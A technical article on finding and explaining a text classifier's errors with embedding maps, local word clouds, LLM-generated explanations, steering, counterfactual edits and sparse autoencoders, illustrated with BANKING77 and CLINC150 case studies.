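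With small groups, many of these differences are due to chance. If a word occurs in 12 of 40 texts under one label and 8 of 40 under another, the shares are 30% and 20%, but the standard error of the difference is almost 10 points. The lists cover hundreds of words, so a few will differ by much more than 10 points by chance alone. It's safer to treat such a word as a reason to read the texts that contain it.

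Comparing two models is harder, because a label can be at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the other without any real change. Checking whether the label's texts still have the same neighbours is more useful than comparing positions.

Before Emblaze animates the change from one model's map to the next, it rotates and scales the maps to match as closely as possible. It can also use a version of UMAP that penalises differences between the maps. Lines called star trails trace each point's path. A trail is wider and darker when more of the text's neighbours have changed:

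$$\text{strength} = 1-\frac{|N_A(x)\cap N_B(x)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(x)$ and $N_B(x)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ under models A and B, and $k$ is normally 100. If 20 of the 100 neighbours stay the same, the strength is 0.8. A long but faint trail means the text has moved on the map together with its neighbours, which is usually uninteresting. The tool also suggests groups of points that have gained and lost similar neighbours, so the user doesn't have to search the whole map.

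Three machine-learning researchers tried Emblaze on their own data for two hours or more. One compared four projections of about 4,900 wines. Another drew five UMAP maps of 1,500 mammogram patches, each with a different random start. A patch labelled as a lesion lay among normal tissue on four of the five maps, and the researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong.

The third case is closest to text classification. A language specialist compared BERT before and after fine-tuning, using 5,000 short phrases from a database of common-sense facts. Phrases containing the word "friend" formed a cluster before fine-tuning but moved apart afterwards, which fitted the specialist's suspicion that the original model relied too much on shared words. None of the three cases compared Emblaze with a similar tool, so they show what people can find with it, but not that they find more than they would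 with two plots. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with animation for the whole map and side-by-side plots for small groups.

### Words that belong to one area

Even with filters, the user has to know where to look. SemLa therefore prints local words on the map, which are words that are frequent in one area and rare elsewhere. Battogtokh and colleagues call their method Localized Word Clouds. It has four steps:

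1. Go through all the texts and record, for each word, the positions of the texts that contain it.
2. Drop every word with fewer occurrences than a threshold $T$.
3. Measure the area that encloses each remaining word's positions, and drop the word if the area is too large.
4. Print each remaining word at the centre of its positions.

In the example below, $T$ is 3 and the largest allowed area is 5. Each of the two frequent words occurs in three texts, so the example uses the area of a triangle as the measure.

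| Word | Positions | Area | Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) | 0.5 | (1.3, 1.3) | Printed |
| card | (0,0), (10,0), (0,10) | 50 | (3.3, 3.3) | Dropped, area too large |
| PIN | (7,7), (7,8) | – | – | Dropped, too rare |

Without the limit on area, the program would print "card" at the word's centre, (3.3, 3.3), where none of the three texts lies.

The user can change both limits and see the result immediately. On BANKING77's 3,080 test queries, Battogtokh and colleagues used frequency thresholds between 5 and 30. A high threshold leaves a few words that describe large areas, while a low one shows words for small groups of queries. Each word appears only once on the map, so the words take up less room than a separate word cloud for every cluster.

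An area that has to enclose every occurrence is sensitive to outliers. If a fourth text with "refund" lies at (9,9), the area grows from 0.5 to 8 and the word disappears, although three of its four texts are still close together. The program could avoid this by ignoring the most distant tenth of the positions. Triangle area also fails when three texts lie on a straight line, because they enclose no area however far apart they are. The average distance from the centre doesn't have this problem.

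Words that appear in two compact areas of the map are harder to handle. For example, customers might write "charge" about both fees and topping up by card. If these queries form two tight groups at opposite ends of the map, the area enclosing them is huge, so the method drops the word even though it would describe both groups well.

### From words to concepts

Customers can ask for the same thing in different words, and each of those words may be too rare to appear on the map. SemLa can therefore represent each local word by a set of more general concepts and run the same method again on those. For example, its concept "extra" covers "spare" and "additional". If several words for the same concept lie close together, the map shows the concept in their place, and clicking on it lists the words.

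The second run uses the local words from the first, so a threshold that is too high at the start can remove the rare words that the concepts were meant to bring together. It therefore makes sense to lower the threshold before switching to concepts. The concepts also come from general knowledge about words, which may not suit the data. For example, "top" is a piece of clothing in everyday language but is usually part of "top up" in BANKING77.

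### Clustering first and naming the clusters afterwards

A more common approach is to divide the texts into clusters and then find words that describe each one. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, presented a widely used version. The program embeds the texts with a pretrained language model, clusters the embeddings and joins all the texts of a cluster into one long document. It then scores each word $t$ in each cluster $c$:

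$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose $A$ is 1,000. "Refund" occurs 30 times in one cluster and 33 times overall, so it scores about 103. "Card" occurs 40 times in the cluster but 3,000 times overall, so it scores about 12. The cluster's name will start with "refund".

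The clustering step often uses HDBSCAN, as in *Discovering Mental Health Research Topics with Topic Modeling* (2023), which applied it after reducing the number of dimensions. HDBSCAN groups texts in dense areas surrounded by sparser ones, and leaves texts in the sparse areas without a cluster. The user sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters.

Battogtokh and colleagues object that clustering takes a lot of computing and that its settings impose arbitrary assumptions on the data. The computing hardly matters for a few thousand short queries. The second objection is more serious, but their own method also has settings, the two limits. Changing a limit only adds or removes words, though, while changing the cluster settings can change the groups themselves.

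The approaches also fail on different data. Clustering works only if the texts form dense groups with gaps between them. Texts with similar labels often have no such gap, so a program may put "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" into one cluster and name it "top-up". Localized Word Clouds does not need gaps. It can print "failed" on one side of the area and "reverted" on the other if customers use those words, but each useful word must occur mainly in one place on the map.

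Every text already has a gold label and a predicted label, so the practitioner can skip clustering and apply the BERTopic formula to the texts grouped by label. Doing this once with the gold labels and once with the predicted labels shows which words are more or less distinctive of a label when the classifier assigns it.

Ren and colleagues automated the clustering approach in Embedding Atlas, Apple's viewer for large sets of embeddings. The program finds dense areas on the finished two-dimensional map and names them at several levels of detail. It keeps the names from overlapping or jumping about as the user zooms. This is fast, but the names depend on the projection. If UMAP has split one label into two pieces, each piece gets its own name, and an artefact of the projection looks like a real division in the data.

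Two of the developers compared the tool's features with those of five other viewers. The team also measured drawing speed on artificial points, and the tool still drew more than ten million at 25 frames a second. They did not run a user study, and neither test shows whether the automatic names are accurate.

### Summaries that change with the zoom

A name that suits a whole region of the map is too vague for a small part of it. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) therefore prepares summaries at several scales. It divides the map into four equal squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. For every square, it joins the texts into one document and picks out the words more typical of that square than of the others, much as BERTopic does for clusters. When the user zooms in, the map switches to the keywords of smaller squares.

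Computing the summaries for 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. The map also has contour lines that show where texts are dense, with keywords at the centres of the densest areas. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which contours alone were not enough because they restricted people's view of local detail.

The squares don't follow the shape of the data, so a border can cut a cluster in two. Their size also matters a lot, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For BANKING77's test set, three rounds of division produce 64 squares with an average of 48 queries each. Five rounds produce 1,024 squares with an average of three queries each, too few for typical words to mean much.

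Wang and colleagues demonstrated WizMap with two invented users and real data. One user explored 63,000 abstracts of language-technology papers from 1980 to 2022 and saw that work on grammar declined while work on question answering grew. The other compared 1.8 million prompts for an image generator with 1.8 million of the resulting images. Both collections cover much broader subjects than a bank's top-up queries. Wang and colleagues left how real users move between the levels for future research.

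Zooming in WizMap or SemLa enlarges the map but doesn't rearrange the points, so if the projection squeezed five labels into one patch, they are still squeezed together in the closer view. Hierarchical projections solve this by drawing a new map at each level. In hierarchical stochastic neighbour embedding (2016), a relative of t-SNE, the first map shows only a selection of representative points, each of which stands for the points around it. When the user selects some of them, the program brings in more of the points they represent and projects only those.

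The new map can use both dimensions to show differences within the selection, so a map of three labels can be far more accurate than the same part of the full map. But the points move, so the user has to find the labels again after each step. For a few thousand queries, a separate PCA map of two or three labels gives most of the benefit.

### Which words put a text where it is

Frequent words describe an area, but they may have little to do with why the model placed the texts there. Liu, North and Faust (2024), in *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings*, measured each word's influence on a text's position directly. They wrote the projection in the same software as the language model, so that a program could compute derivatives through both. For word $f_j$ in text $i$, with map position $(v_{i,x}, v_{i,y})$, the influence is

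$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial v_{i,x}}{\partial f_j}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial v_{i,y}}{\partial f_j}\right)^2}.$$

The two derivatives measure how far the point would shift sideways and upwards for a tiny change in the word's input. If they are 3 and 4 for "reverted", its influence is 5, and if they are 0.3 and 0.4 for "my", its influence is 0.5. The derivatives also show which way a word pulls the text, but the researchers found the directions inconsistent and used only the size.

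To make a word cloud, the program takes the twenty most influential words of each text and groups the texts that share one of them. It prints each word at the average position of its group, in a size that reflects its total influence. A user can also open one text and see its words shaded by influence.

The researchers showed that the result depends on both the model and the projection. On COVID-19 articles about four risk factors, the words for pretrained BERT had no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, "smoking", "cancer", "kidney" and "neurological" appeared among the matching articles. On BBC articles about sport and technology, MDS and t-SNE produced different word clouds. When the researchers used BERT's attention values instead, the words were the same for both projections, so they can't explain the projection's effect.

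These comparisons don't show that the words are the right explanation, and the researchers did not test them with users. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing "failed" with "reverted" is a large one. BANKING77 queries average 12 words, so a limit of twenty words per text would exclude almost nothing, and a practitioner should set it to two or three. The method needs two passes through the model and the projection for each text. Each pass takes about a second, so the test set would take around an hour and three-quarters.

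### Descriptions written by language models

Keywords leave the user to guess how they fit together. Several tools from 2026 ask a language model for a description in sentences instead.

*LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) lets the user draw a loop around some points and get a short description of how they differ from the rest. The paper compares three kinds of input for the model, GPT-5-mini: summary statistics of the selected and unselected points, a 20% sample of the raw data, and all the raw data. Statistics were the most reliable. For data about a bank's marketing calls, descriptions based on statistics repeatedly included the finding that customers who took up the offer were more likely to have no housing loan (57% against 37%). Descriptions based on the sample never included this and often used vague phrases such as "much more common". The full data did not fit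 into the model's input for two of the four datasets.

All four datasets were tables of numbers and categories, about penguins, bank customers, food and shoppers, so the results may not apply to text. Still, one failure is relevant to finding label overlaps. The model didn't recognise that a cluster of penguins contained several species, whichever of the three inputs it was given. On a classifier's map, the program should count the gold and predicted labels in the selection and include these counts in the prompt, because a mixture of labels is often the most important thing for the practitioner to know.

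A description can also cover an area's surroundings. *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that looks for four patterns on a map: clusters, denser groups within them, outliers, and texts between two clusters. For each pattern, CAPE sends GPT-4o short summaries of the texts, their neighbours on the map and the nearby clusters. GPT-4o then writes an explanation of what the texts are about and how they relate to the area around them.

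The researchers demonstrated CAPE on 216 newsgroup posts and 252 papers about visualisation. They also asked ten people, mostly computer science students, to rank three explanations for each of eight patterns in the newsgroup posts. CAPE's explanation came first in 64 of the 80 rankings, a description by the same model without the map came first in 16, and a list of seven keywords never came first. Participants called the keywords vague. This is some evidence against local words too, although SemLa users can click through to the texts behind them, which the study's keyword lists didn't allow.

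The participants judged how helpful the explanations were, not whether they were correct. CAPE doesn't check the map against the embeddings. If t-SNE has wrongly split a label into two clusters, the model is still asked to explain how they differ and will probably produce an explanation. The same problem arises with a text that lies between two labels only on the map. A more cautious version would give the model each text's neighbours in the embedding space and mention any disagreement with the map.

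### Maps that users reshape

With all of these methods, the positions come from the model's embeddings. Other work from 2026 lets users change the layout itself, an approach known as steering. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, ask the user to group a few texts that belong together. A language model writes a description of each group. It then looks for other texts that fit, and writes a short note for each about how it matches the group. The program embeds this note and mixes it with the text's original embedding:

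$$E' = (1-\alpha)E_{\text{base}} + \alpha E_{\text{aug}}$$

Finally, it projects the mixed embeddings. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the map unchanged, to 1, which replaces the embeddings with those of the notes.

In a demonstration with 120 Amazon reviews, the researchers arranged the same texts first by product type and then by customer satisfaction. They consider both maps legitimate because they see a projection as a workspace that depends on the analyst's purpose. This view is reasonable for exploring texts before anyone has designed the labels. A bank, for example, could arrange its customers' messages by product and then by urgency.

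A steered map is misleading, however, for finding a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gives a "failed top-up" query and a "reverted top-up" query the same embedding, but the language model writes different notes for them. If the notes' embeddings are 1 apart and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the steered embeddings are 0.75 apart. The map then shows two separate labels, even though the classification head receives identical vectors and can't tell the queries apart. Steering can also draw together texts that the classifier easily distinguishes.

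A tidier steered map is not evidence of a better model either. Using 112 papers about visualisation, the researchers simulated a user who picked five examples from each of four known subject groups, then measured how well the map separated those same groups. Separation was greatest at $\alpha=1$, when none of the original embeddings remained.

This method needs a call to the language model for almost every text. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, reduced that to a single call in which the model describes all the groups. For each group, the program combines the description's embedding with the average of the user's examples to get a prototype. It then moves every sufficiently similar text towards the nearest prototypes. On about 5,000 COVID-19 articles, this cut the cost from $32.35 to 2.5 cents. The groups were about as well separated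 as with one call per text, but the neighbourhoods improved less because all the texts in a group move towards the same point.

The same test shows that a map can look clean and still contain mistakes. The finished map showed four distinct regions, but 21% of the articles that the program moved had the wrong group as their best match, so a practitioner who trusted the map would have misjudged those articles. The researchers also tried the method on 2,583 photographs of people's activities, and the best match was right for 70% of them.

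*KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) goes further and lets users change the model. They sort keywords into groups, such as "nicotine" and "smoker" in one and "tumour" and "chemotherapy" in another. The program finds texts containing these words and discards those that fit another group about equally well, because a crime report may mention a baseball bat without being about sport. It then fine-tunes the encoder to bring each group's texts together and push different groups apart.

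Eight people tried this keyword method on newsgroup posts and compared it with an older system, DeepSI, in which users drag whole documents around the map. They took 3.35 minutes on average with keywords and 7.30 with documents, and all eight preferred the keywords overall. They saved time with keywords by not reading the documents, but five of the eight found the documents more helpful for understanding the topics.

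After such tuning, the map again shows a real model's embeddings, but that model differs from the original. If a bank tuned its classifier's encoder this way, the old classification head would no longer match the embeddings and would need retraining. To explain errors customers have already run into, the bank would still need the map from before the tuning.

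## Tracing a group of errors to its cause

Error analysis with a map starts from all the errors, narrows to two labels and then to single texts, and ends with a claim about the cause that somebody can test. The usual steps are:

1. Filter the map to the errors, and see which labels the classifier misses or overuses.
2. Sort the confusion table by frequency and choose a pair of labels.
3. Show the texts of both labels on the map.
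4. Compare the words that are common under each label and in the misclassified texts.
5. Open the misclassified texts one by one and look at which words mattered to each prediction.
6. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "the word 'card' pushes queries towards the label 'top-up by card charge'".
7. Edit some texts so that only the suspected cause changes, and see whether the predictions change too.

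Battogtokh and colleagues carried out the first six steps on BANKING77 and CLINC150. They replaced the seventh with retraining the BANKING77 classifier, which tests a slightly different claim.

### The word "card" in BANKING77

For the first case, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on BANKING77's training queries and ran it on the 3,080 test queries. It got 88.67% of them right and made 349 errors. "Top-up by card charge" was one of the two labels it most often assigned wrongly, with 11 errors. The top row of the sorted confusion table also involved this label, which the classifier had given to three queries whose gold label was "getting spare card". The researchers set out to explain those three errors and the overuse of the label.

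The outlines of the two labels crossed on the map. SemLa printed the local words that occurred more than 20 times. "Card" was where the outlines overlapped, while "top" and "up" were only inside the top-up label's outline. "Card" was the most common word across the two labels, appearing in 53 of their 80 queries (66.3%), as you would expect from the label names. The researchers then opened the three misclassified queries. In each one, SemLa's explanation connected "card" to both labels, which suggested to them that the classifier associated the word more strongly with the wrong label.

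Next, they compared the queries that the classifier had put under "top-up by card charge" with those it had put under "getting spare card". "Card" occurred in more of the first group, although each label has 40 queries. They also compared the first group with the queries that really have the label "top-up by card charge". "Card" was more common in the first group, and "top" and "up" were less common. They concluded that the classifier gave too much weight to "card", a common word under many labels, when it chose "top-up by card charge".

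Based on this, they trained the classifier a little further on a small set of "top-up by card charge" queries without the word "card", along with queries containing "card" from the labels that the classifier had confused with "top-up by card charge". For comparison, they also trained it on queries from the same labels without filtering by the word.

| Further training | Accuracy | Correct out of 3,080 |
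|---|---|---|
| None | 88.67% | 2,731 |
| Queries chosen by the word "card" | 88.90% | 2,738 |
| Queries from the same labels, unfiltered | 88.77% | 2,734 |

The filtered set removed every confusion between "top-up by card charge" and the targeted labels. The unfiltered set was larger but left some of these confusions.

### How much three errors can prove

Three errors among 40 queries is a rate of 7.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The top row of the confusion table might also be due to chance. If 349 errors were scattered at random over the 5,852 possible pairs of gold and predicted labels, at least one pair would get three or more about 18% of the time. Errors between similar labels are more likely than random scatter would predict, so the pair is still a sensible place to look, but three errors are weak evidence that anything is specially wrong with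 it.

The word "card" can't be enough on its own to cause this mistake, which weakens the evidence from the word counts. Of the 80 queries, 53 contain "card" and only 40 are about top-ups, so at least 13 "getting spare card" queries contain the word. The classifier put only three queries from that label under "top-up by card charge", so at least ten others contained "card" without being misclassified this way.

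The comparison of predicted and gold queries would also have given much the same result whatever had caused the errors. Most labels that people might confuse with the top-up label are about cards, so wrongly added queries will nearly always raise the share of queries containing "card" and lower the share containing "top". For example, suppose 28 of the 40 real top-up queries (70%) contain "card". The classifier finds 35 of the 40, including 24 with the word, and wrongly adds 11 queries from other labels, ten of them with the word. The predicted group then has "card" in 34 of its 46 queries (74%). All these figures are invented except the 40 and the 11.

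The retraining is better evidence because it includes a comparison. If any extra training on these labels were enough, the larger unfiltered set should have done at least as well. But the two results differ by only four queries out of 3,080, and two training runs on the same data can easily differ by more. Both gains may also be overstated, since the researchers used the test errors to choose which labels got extra training. Repeating each kind of training with ten seeds would take little compute and would show whether the filter matters.

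Better training might have prevented some of the errors, since the fine-tuned BERT from 2020 made only about 195 on the same test set, compared with this classifier's 349. Wrong gold labels are another possible cause, and the practitioner should rule them out before concluding that a word caused the errors.

### Country names in CLINC150

The second case involved another fine-tuned BERT-base, tested on CLINC150's 4,500 test texts. Its most common mistake was to label questions about vaccines as "cancel reservation", although the two labels seem to have nothing in common.

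Battogtokh and colleagues clicked on the pair in the confusion table to see both labels on the map, but the local words showed no connection. They then switched from words to concepts. The "cancel reservation" texts mentioned many countries, including Spain, Mexico, China and Zimbabwe, and every misclassified vaccine question contained "cuba". No "cancel reservation" text contained "cuba", so a search for shared words would have found nothing. The researchers suggest that the classifier treated "cuba" as similar to the other country names.

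The concept view is useful here because nobody would have thought to compare these two labels. But the word "cuba" doesn't fully explain the errors. People asking about travel vaccines also tend to name a country, so country names should point to "vaccines" at least as strongly as to "cancel reservation". Something else must have led the classifier to choose "cancel reservation". Perhaps "cuba" was rare in the training texts, or the misclassified questions shared an unusual phrase. If one crowd worker wrote them all, they may share several features, of which "cuba" is only the easiest to see.

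### Explaining a single prediction

For step 5, SemLa has two kinds of view. The simpler kind shows how important each word was to the prediction. One way to measure importance is to delete the word and record how much the probability of the predicted label falls. LIME, a widely used method, deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. Other measures use the derivatives of the label's score.

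These measures can disagree for good reasons. In a query that contains both "card" and "Visa", deleting either word may barely change the classifier's output because the other remains, so single deletions make both look unimportant. LIME also includes versions with both words deleted, which can show that the prediction depends on at least one of them.

SemLa draws one bar for each word and gives each measure its own segment of the bar. In this invented example, three measures each run from 0 to 1:

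| Word | Deletion | LIME | Derivative | Height of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| spare | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The bars for "card" and "spare" are equally tall, but all three measures give "card" some weight, while most of the height for "spare" comes from one. The heights alone don't show this difference. The measures also have to be on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will determine the order of the words. Agreement between the measures doesn't guarantee faithfulness (how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes).

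Word importance doesn't explain why the classifier chose one label over a similar one. "Card" might be important to a prediction because it strongly supports both labels. SemLa's other kind of view is contrastive. To explain the choice between labels, it shows the query beside the closest text with the same label and a text with a different label. For one of the three BANKING77 errors, an example of "getting spare card" appeared on the left and an example of "top-up by card charge" on the right.

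One display draws links between the words of the three texts, and another shows how much each word adds to the similarities between the texts. There is also a plain-language summary. If "card" links strongly to the top-up example and "spare" links only weakly to the spare-card example, the practitioner has a specific idea to test.

It helps to know when such links are exact. Suppose a model embeds a text as the average of its token vectors. If one text has tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and another has $b_1,\dots,b_m$, the inner product of their embeddings is

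$$a\cdot b = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_i\cdot b_j,$$

so every pair of tokens contributes a definite share of the similarity. A classifier that uses only the first token's vector has no such division, and links between words can only approximate what it does. Even in the exact case, the vector for "card" contains information about the words around it. A strong link at "card" may partly come from "top up" next to it.

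The result also depends on the choice of examples. Another top-up query might not mention a card, and then the link would disappear. Looking at five contrast texts instead of one takes a minute and shows whether the link is typical.

### Testing the hypothesis by editing texts

*TACRED Revisited* (2020), a paper on relation extraction, describes a better way to test an idea about errors. Relation extraction is the task of deciding how two named things in a sentence are related, such as a person and an employer. One suspected cause of errors was a third name of the same type in the sentence. The method first collects all the sentences with such a name, including those the model got right, and checks whether their error rate is above average. It then replaces the extra names and checks whether the wrong predictions change.

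The first half of this needs no new texts. For BANKING77, the practitioner would compare the error rates of "getting spare card" queries with and without the word "card". If the rates are about the same, that is already evidence against the hypothesis.

The second half would be the missing test in both of SemLa's case studies. What follows is a proposal, and Battogtokh and colleagues did not run it. Let $A$ be "getting spare card", $B$ "top-up by card charge", $x$ a query with the word "card", and $x'$ the same query without it. The effect of the word is

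$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} - \log\frac{p_B(x')}{p_A(x')},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. The logarithm of their ratio equals the difference between the two labels' scores before the softmax, so the other 75 labels have no effect on it. If the probabilities of $B$ and $A$ are 0.50 and 0.40 before the edit and 0.25 and 0.65 after it, $\Delta$ is about 1.18. A positive value means that "card" was pushing the query towards the top-up label.

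This measures a shift even when the predicted label stays the same, so the practitioner can use every query that contains the word. Suppose the average $\Delta$ over 60 queries is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.5 to 1.3. With only the three misclassified queries and the same standard deviation, it would run from −2.8 to 4.6, which is too wide to be useful. The test set has only 40 queries for each label, so somebody may need to write more queries that contain the word.

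Deleting "card" often leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier may react to the broken grammar. Replacing the word avoids this, as when "Can I get a second card for my daughter?" becomes "Can I get a second one for my daughter?" The practitioner also needs a control, because any edit changes the scores a little. Replacing a different word in the same queries shows how much the scores shift when the edit shouldn't matter. Someone should also check that the gold label still fits after each edit, since a changed prediction may be correct if the edit changed the query's meaning.

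For CLINC150, replacing "cuba" with two kinds of word would separate three explanations that the map can't tell apart.

| Cause of the errors | "cuba" becomes "norway" | "cuba" becomes "college" |
|---|---|---|
| Country names in general | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| "cuba" in particular | Errors disappear | Errors disappear |
| Something else in the questions | Errors remain | Errors remain |

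The reverse edit, adding "cuba" to vaccine questions that the classifier gets right, is just as useful. If the classifier still gets 50 such questions right after the edit, "cuba" causes the error only in combination with something else. Real results will be less tidy than the table. Some errors will disappear and others will remain, which is another reason to measure the shift in scores as well as the labels.

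An edit shows what the classifier does with a word, but not how it learned to do so. To find that out, the practitioner has to count how often the word occurs under each label in the training texts and retrain with those counts changed. SemLa's retraining experiment and the proposed edits therefore complement each other.

### Explanations that software checks for itself

Steps 4 to 6 take time, and a newer tool, *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to do much of that work. It uses a graph instead of a map. It sorts word embeddings by length into overlapping ranges and clusters the embeddings within each range. Each cluster becomes a node, and the tool links two nodes if they share embeddings. The user picks a node or a path, and GPT-4o describes what the words in it have in common.

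A second program then checks the description. For each word in the node, a language model writes five versions of the sentence it appears in, each with one other word changed. The program keeps a version if the embedding of the original word stays close enough to the rest of the node. GPT-4o then describes the changed sentences too, and the cosine similarity between the two descriptions is the consistency score. In a BERT fine-tuned to label the roles of prepositions, the tool's description of how "since" shifts between meaning "from that time" and "because" scored 0.8.

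Yan and colleagues stress that the score measures stability, not correctness. The program also makes causes harder to find by discarding the edits that move a word out of its node, since those edits would show what put it there. A vague description will tend to score well because it fits the edited sentences as easily as the originals. One of the six researchers who tried the tool called its explanations "mostly accurate but a bit generic".

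In about half of the 26 cases in that study, the participants had no hypothesis of their own before they read the tool's explanation. One participant could not interpret a node with words such as "continue", "remain" and "account". The tool suggested that these were verbs about ongoing states in an economic context, and the participant accepted this after checking the sentences. The explanation may be right, but people who start without a hypothesis will find it harder to notice a wrong explanation, so it helps to write down a guess before reading the tool's.

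The tool's most promising feature for error analysis is still exploratory, according to its designers. The user picks two sentences that contain the same word, and the language model turns one into the other through a series of small edits, while the graph shows how the word's embedding moves. In an example with "about", 13 intermediate sentences took the word from meaning "approximately" to introducing the topic of a conversation and then the source of a feeling. The embedding jumped first when "20 minutes" became "the car repair", and again when "some thoughts" became "doubts".

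The same idea would work with a text classifier, although the tool deals with single words. A practitioner could turn a "getting spare card" query into a top-up query one word at a time and note which edit changes the predicted label. The label may change at a different word if the edits come in a different order, so it's worth trying several orders.

### Features from inside the classifier

The classifier may not use any of SemLa's general-purpose concepts. Researchers can look for the concepts it does use with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds each of a model's internal vectors from a few of them. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea, such as sports statistics or hostages.

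*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that relates a sparse autoencoder's features to a classifier's errors. The paper's example is a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The classifier represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active for any token.

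The 6,144 features are too many to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it makes a confusion matrix from the articles in which at least one token activates that feature. The user then chooses a kind of error, such as science articles that the classifier labels as business, and SAEfarer puts the features with the highest share of that error among their articles first. The user can read snippets of text that activate each feature and type in new text to see whether it does too.

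A feature can have a high share of errors because it is active in very few articles. A feature that is active in three articles, two of them errors, scores 67% and outranks one that is active in 200 articles, 60 of them errors. The table also shows how often each feature is active, which helps the user spot this. The problem would be serious with 77 labels, because a particular confusion might happen only three times. A search through thousands of features would then probably find several that are active in all three texts by chance.

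Features also respond to a wider range of text than their strongest activations suggest. One responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded to the Space Shuttle and, more weakly, to somebody who "shuttled" from one place to another. SAEfarer's ranking counts strong and weak activations alike.

Five doctoral students tried the tool for half an hour each and found the rankings helpful. But they saw only a few words around each activation, and in some cases couldn't tell whether the classifier or the gold label was wrong. Some also doubted the quality of the features. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the rankings show only correlation. As with "card" in SemLa's first case, a feature at the top of the list may not be the cause of the errors.

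It is possible to test a feature directly by switching it off. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, set one feature to zero, rebuild the vector from the rest and pass it through the remaining layers. They count how often the predicted label changes and measure how far the probabilities move:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|p_c-p'_c\right|$$

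Here $p_c$ and $p'_c$ are the probabilities of label $c$ before and after. If the probabilities of three labels change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the result is 0.3.

They report these figures both for all texts and for only the texts that activate the feature. In fine-grained classification, the second set is more informative. A feature for country names might be active in 5% of CLINC150's texts and change the predicted label for a fifth of those. That would be only 1% of predictions over the whole dataset, so the feature would look harmless.

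The autoencoder works on one vector per text (for BERT, the first token's), so its features describe whole texts. It needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 training examples, and BANKING77's 10,003 training queries are just above the minimum. Switching a feature off, unlike editing the text, can't produce an ungrammatical sentence. But the practitioner has to trust that the feature means what its examples suggest, whereas an edit such as replacing "cuba" with "norway" is easy to understand.

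Movva et al. (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use features to generate hypotheses about what predicts an outcome in labelled texts, such as whether a headline attracts readers, and describe each hypothesis in words. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many significant findings as the methods they compared it with. A practitioner could use "the classifier got this text wrong" as the outcome, though with 349 errors from many different causes, the findings might be few or weak.

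A sparse autoencoder is probably not the right place to start. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor data, but that simple methods without them gave similar results. For a few hundred short queries, counting words and editing texts takes very little effort. An autoencoder makes more sense when those methods have failed, for instance when the misclassified texts clearly belong together but share no word or concept that anyone can name.

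## What a position on the map says about the decision

Two queries can be close together on a map even if the classifier represents them with dissimilar vectors. Even when their vectors are similar, the classifier may label them for different reasons. So if two neighboring queries on a map of BANKING77's test set both have the predicted label "failed top-up", that doesn't show that the classifier decided both in the same way.

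A projection can place two texts close together on the map even when their vectors are far apart. Texts with similar vectors can also get different labels if the vectors lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Even when the labels match, the two vectors may depend on different words. For example, the prediction for the customer query "my top-up was declined" may depend on the word "top-up", which doesn't appear in "the money I added never arrived".

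### What the classification head uses

The simple head described earlier multiplies the embedding by a table of weights. Most heads also add a constant to each label's score, called the bias. A label $i$ with weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ gets the score

$$s_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i,$$

and the classifier prefers label $i$ to label $j$ when

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot h + (b_i-b_j) > 0.$$

The choice therefore depends only on the differences between the two weight vectors and between the two biases. The points where the left-hand side is zero form the decision boundary between the labels. This boundary is flat, like a plane in three dimensions, and at right angles to $w_i-w_j$. An embedding can move any distance parallel to it without changing the choice.

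BANKING77's 77 labels have 2,926 pairwise boundaries, but every difference between two labels' weight vectors is a combination of the 76 differences between the first label's vector and each of the others. An embedding of 1,024 numbers therefore has at least 948 independent directions that don't affect any label's probability. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP treat a difference along one of these directions like any other difference of the same size.

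The flat boundaries also mean that each predicted label occupies a single region of the embedding space. If two embeddings both get the label "failed top-up", so does every point on the straight line between them, because the difference between that label's score and any other label's score changes linearly along the line and is positive at both ends. So if a predicted label forms two separate clusters on the map, the head still applies the same rule to both. The texts in the two clusters may still differ in meaning, and the encoder may process them differently in its earlier layers.

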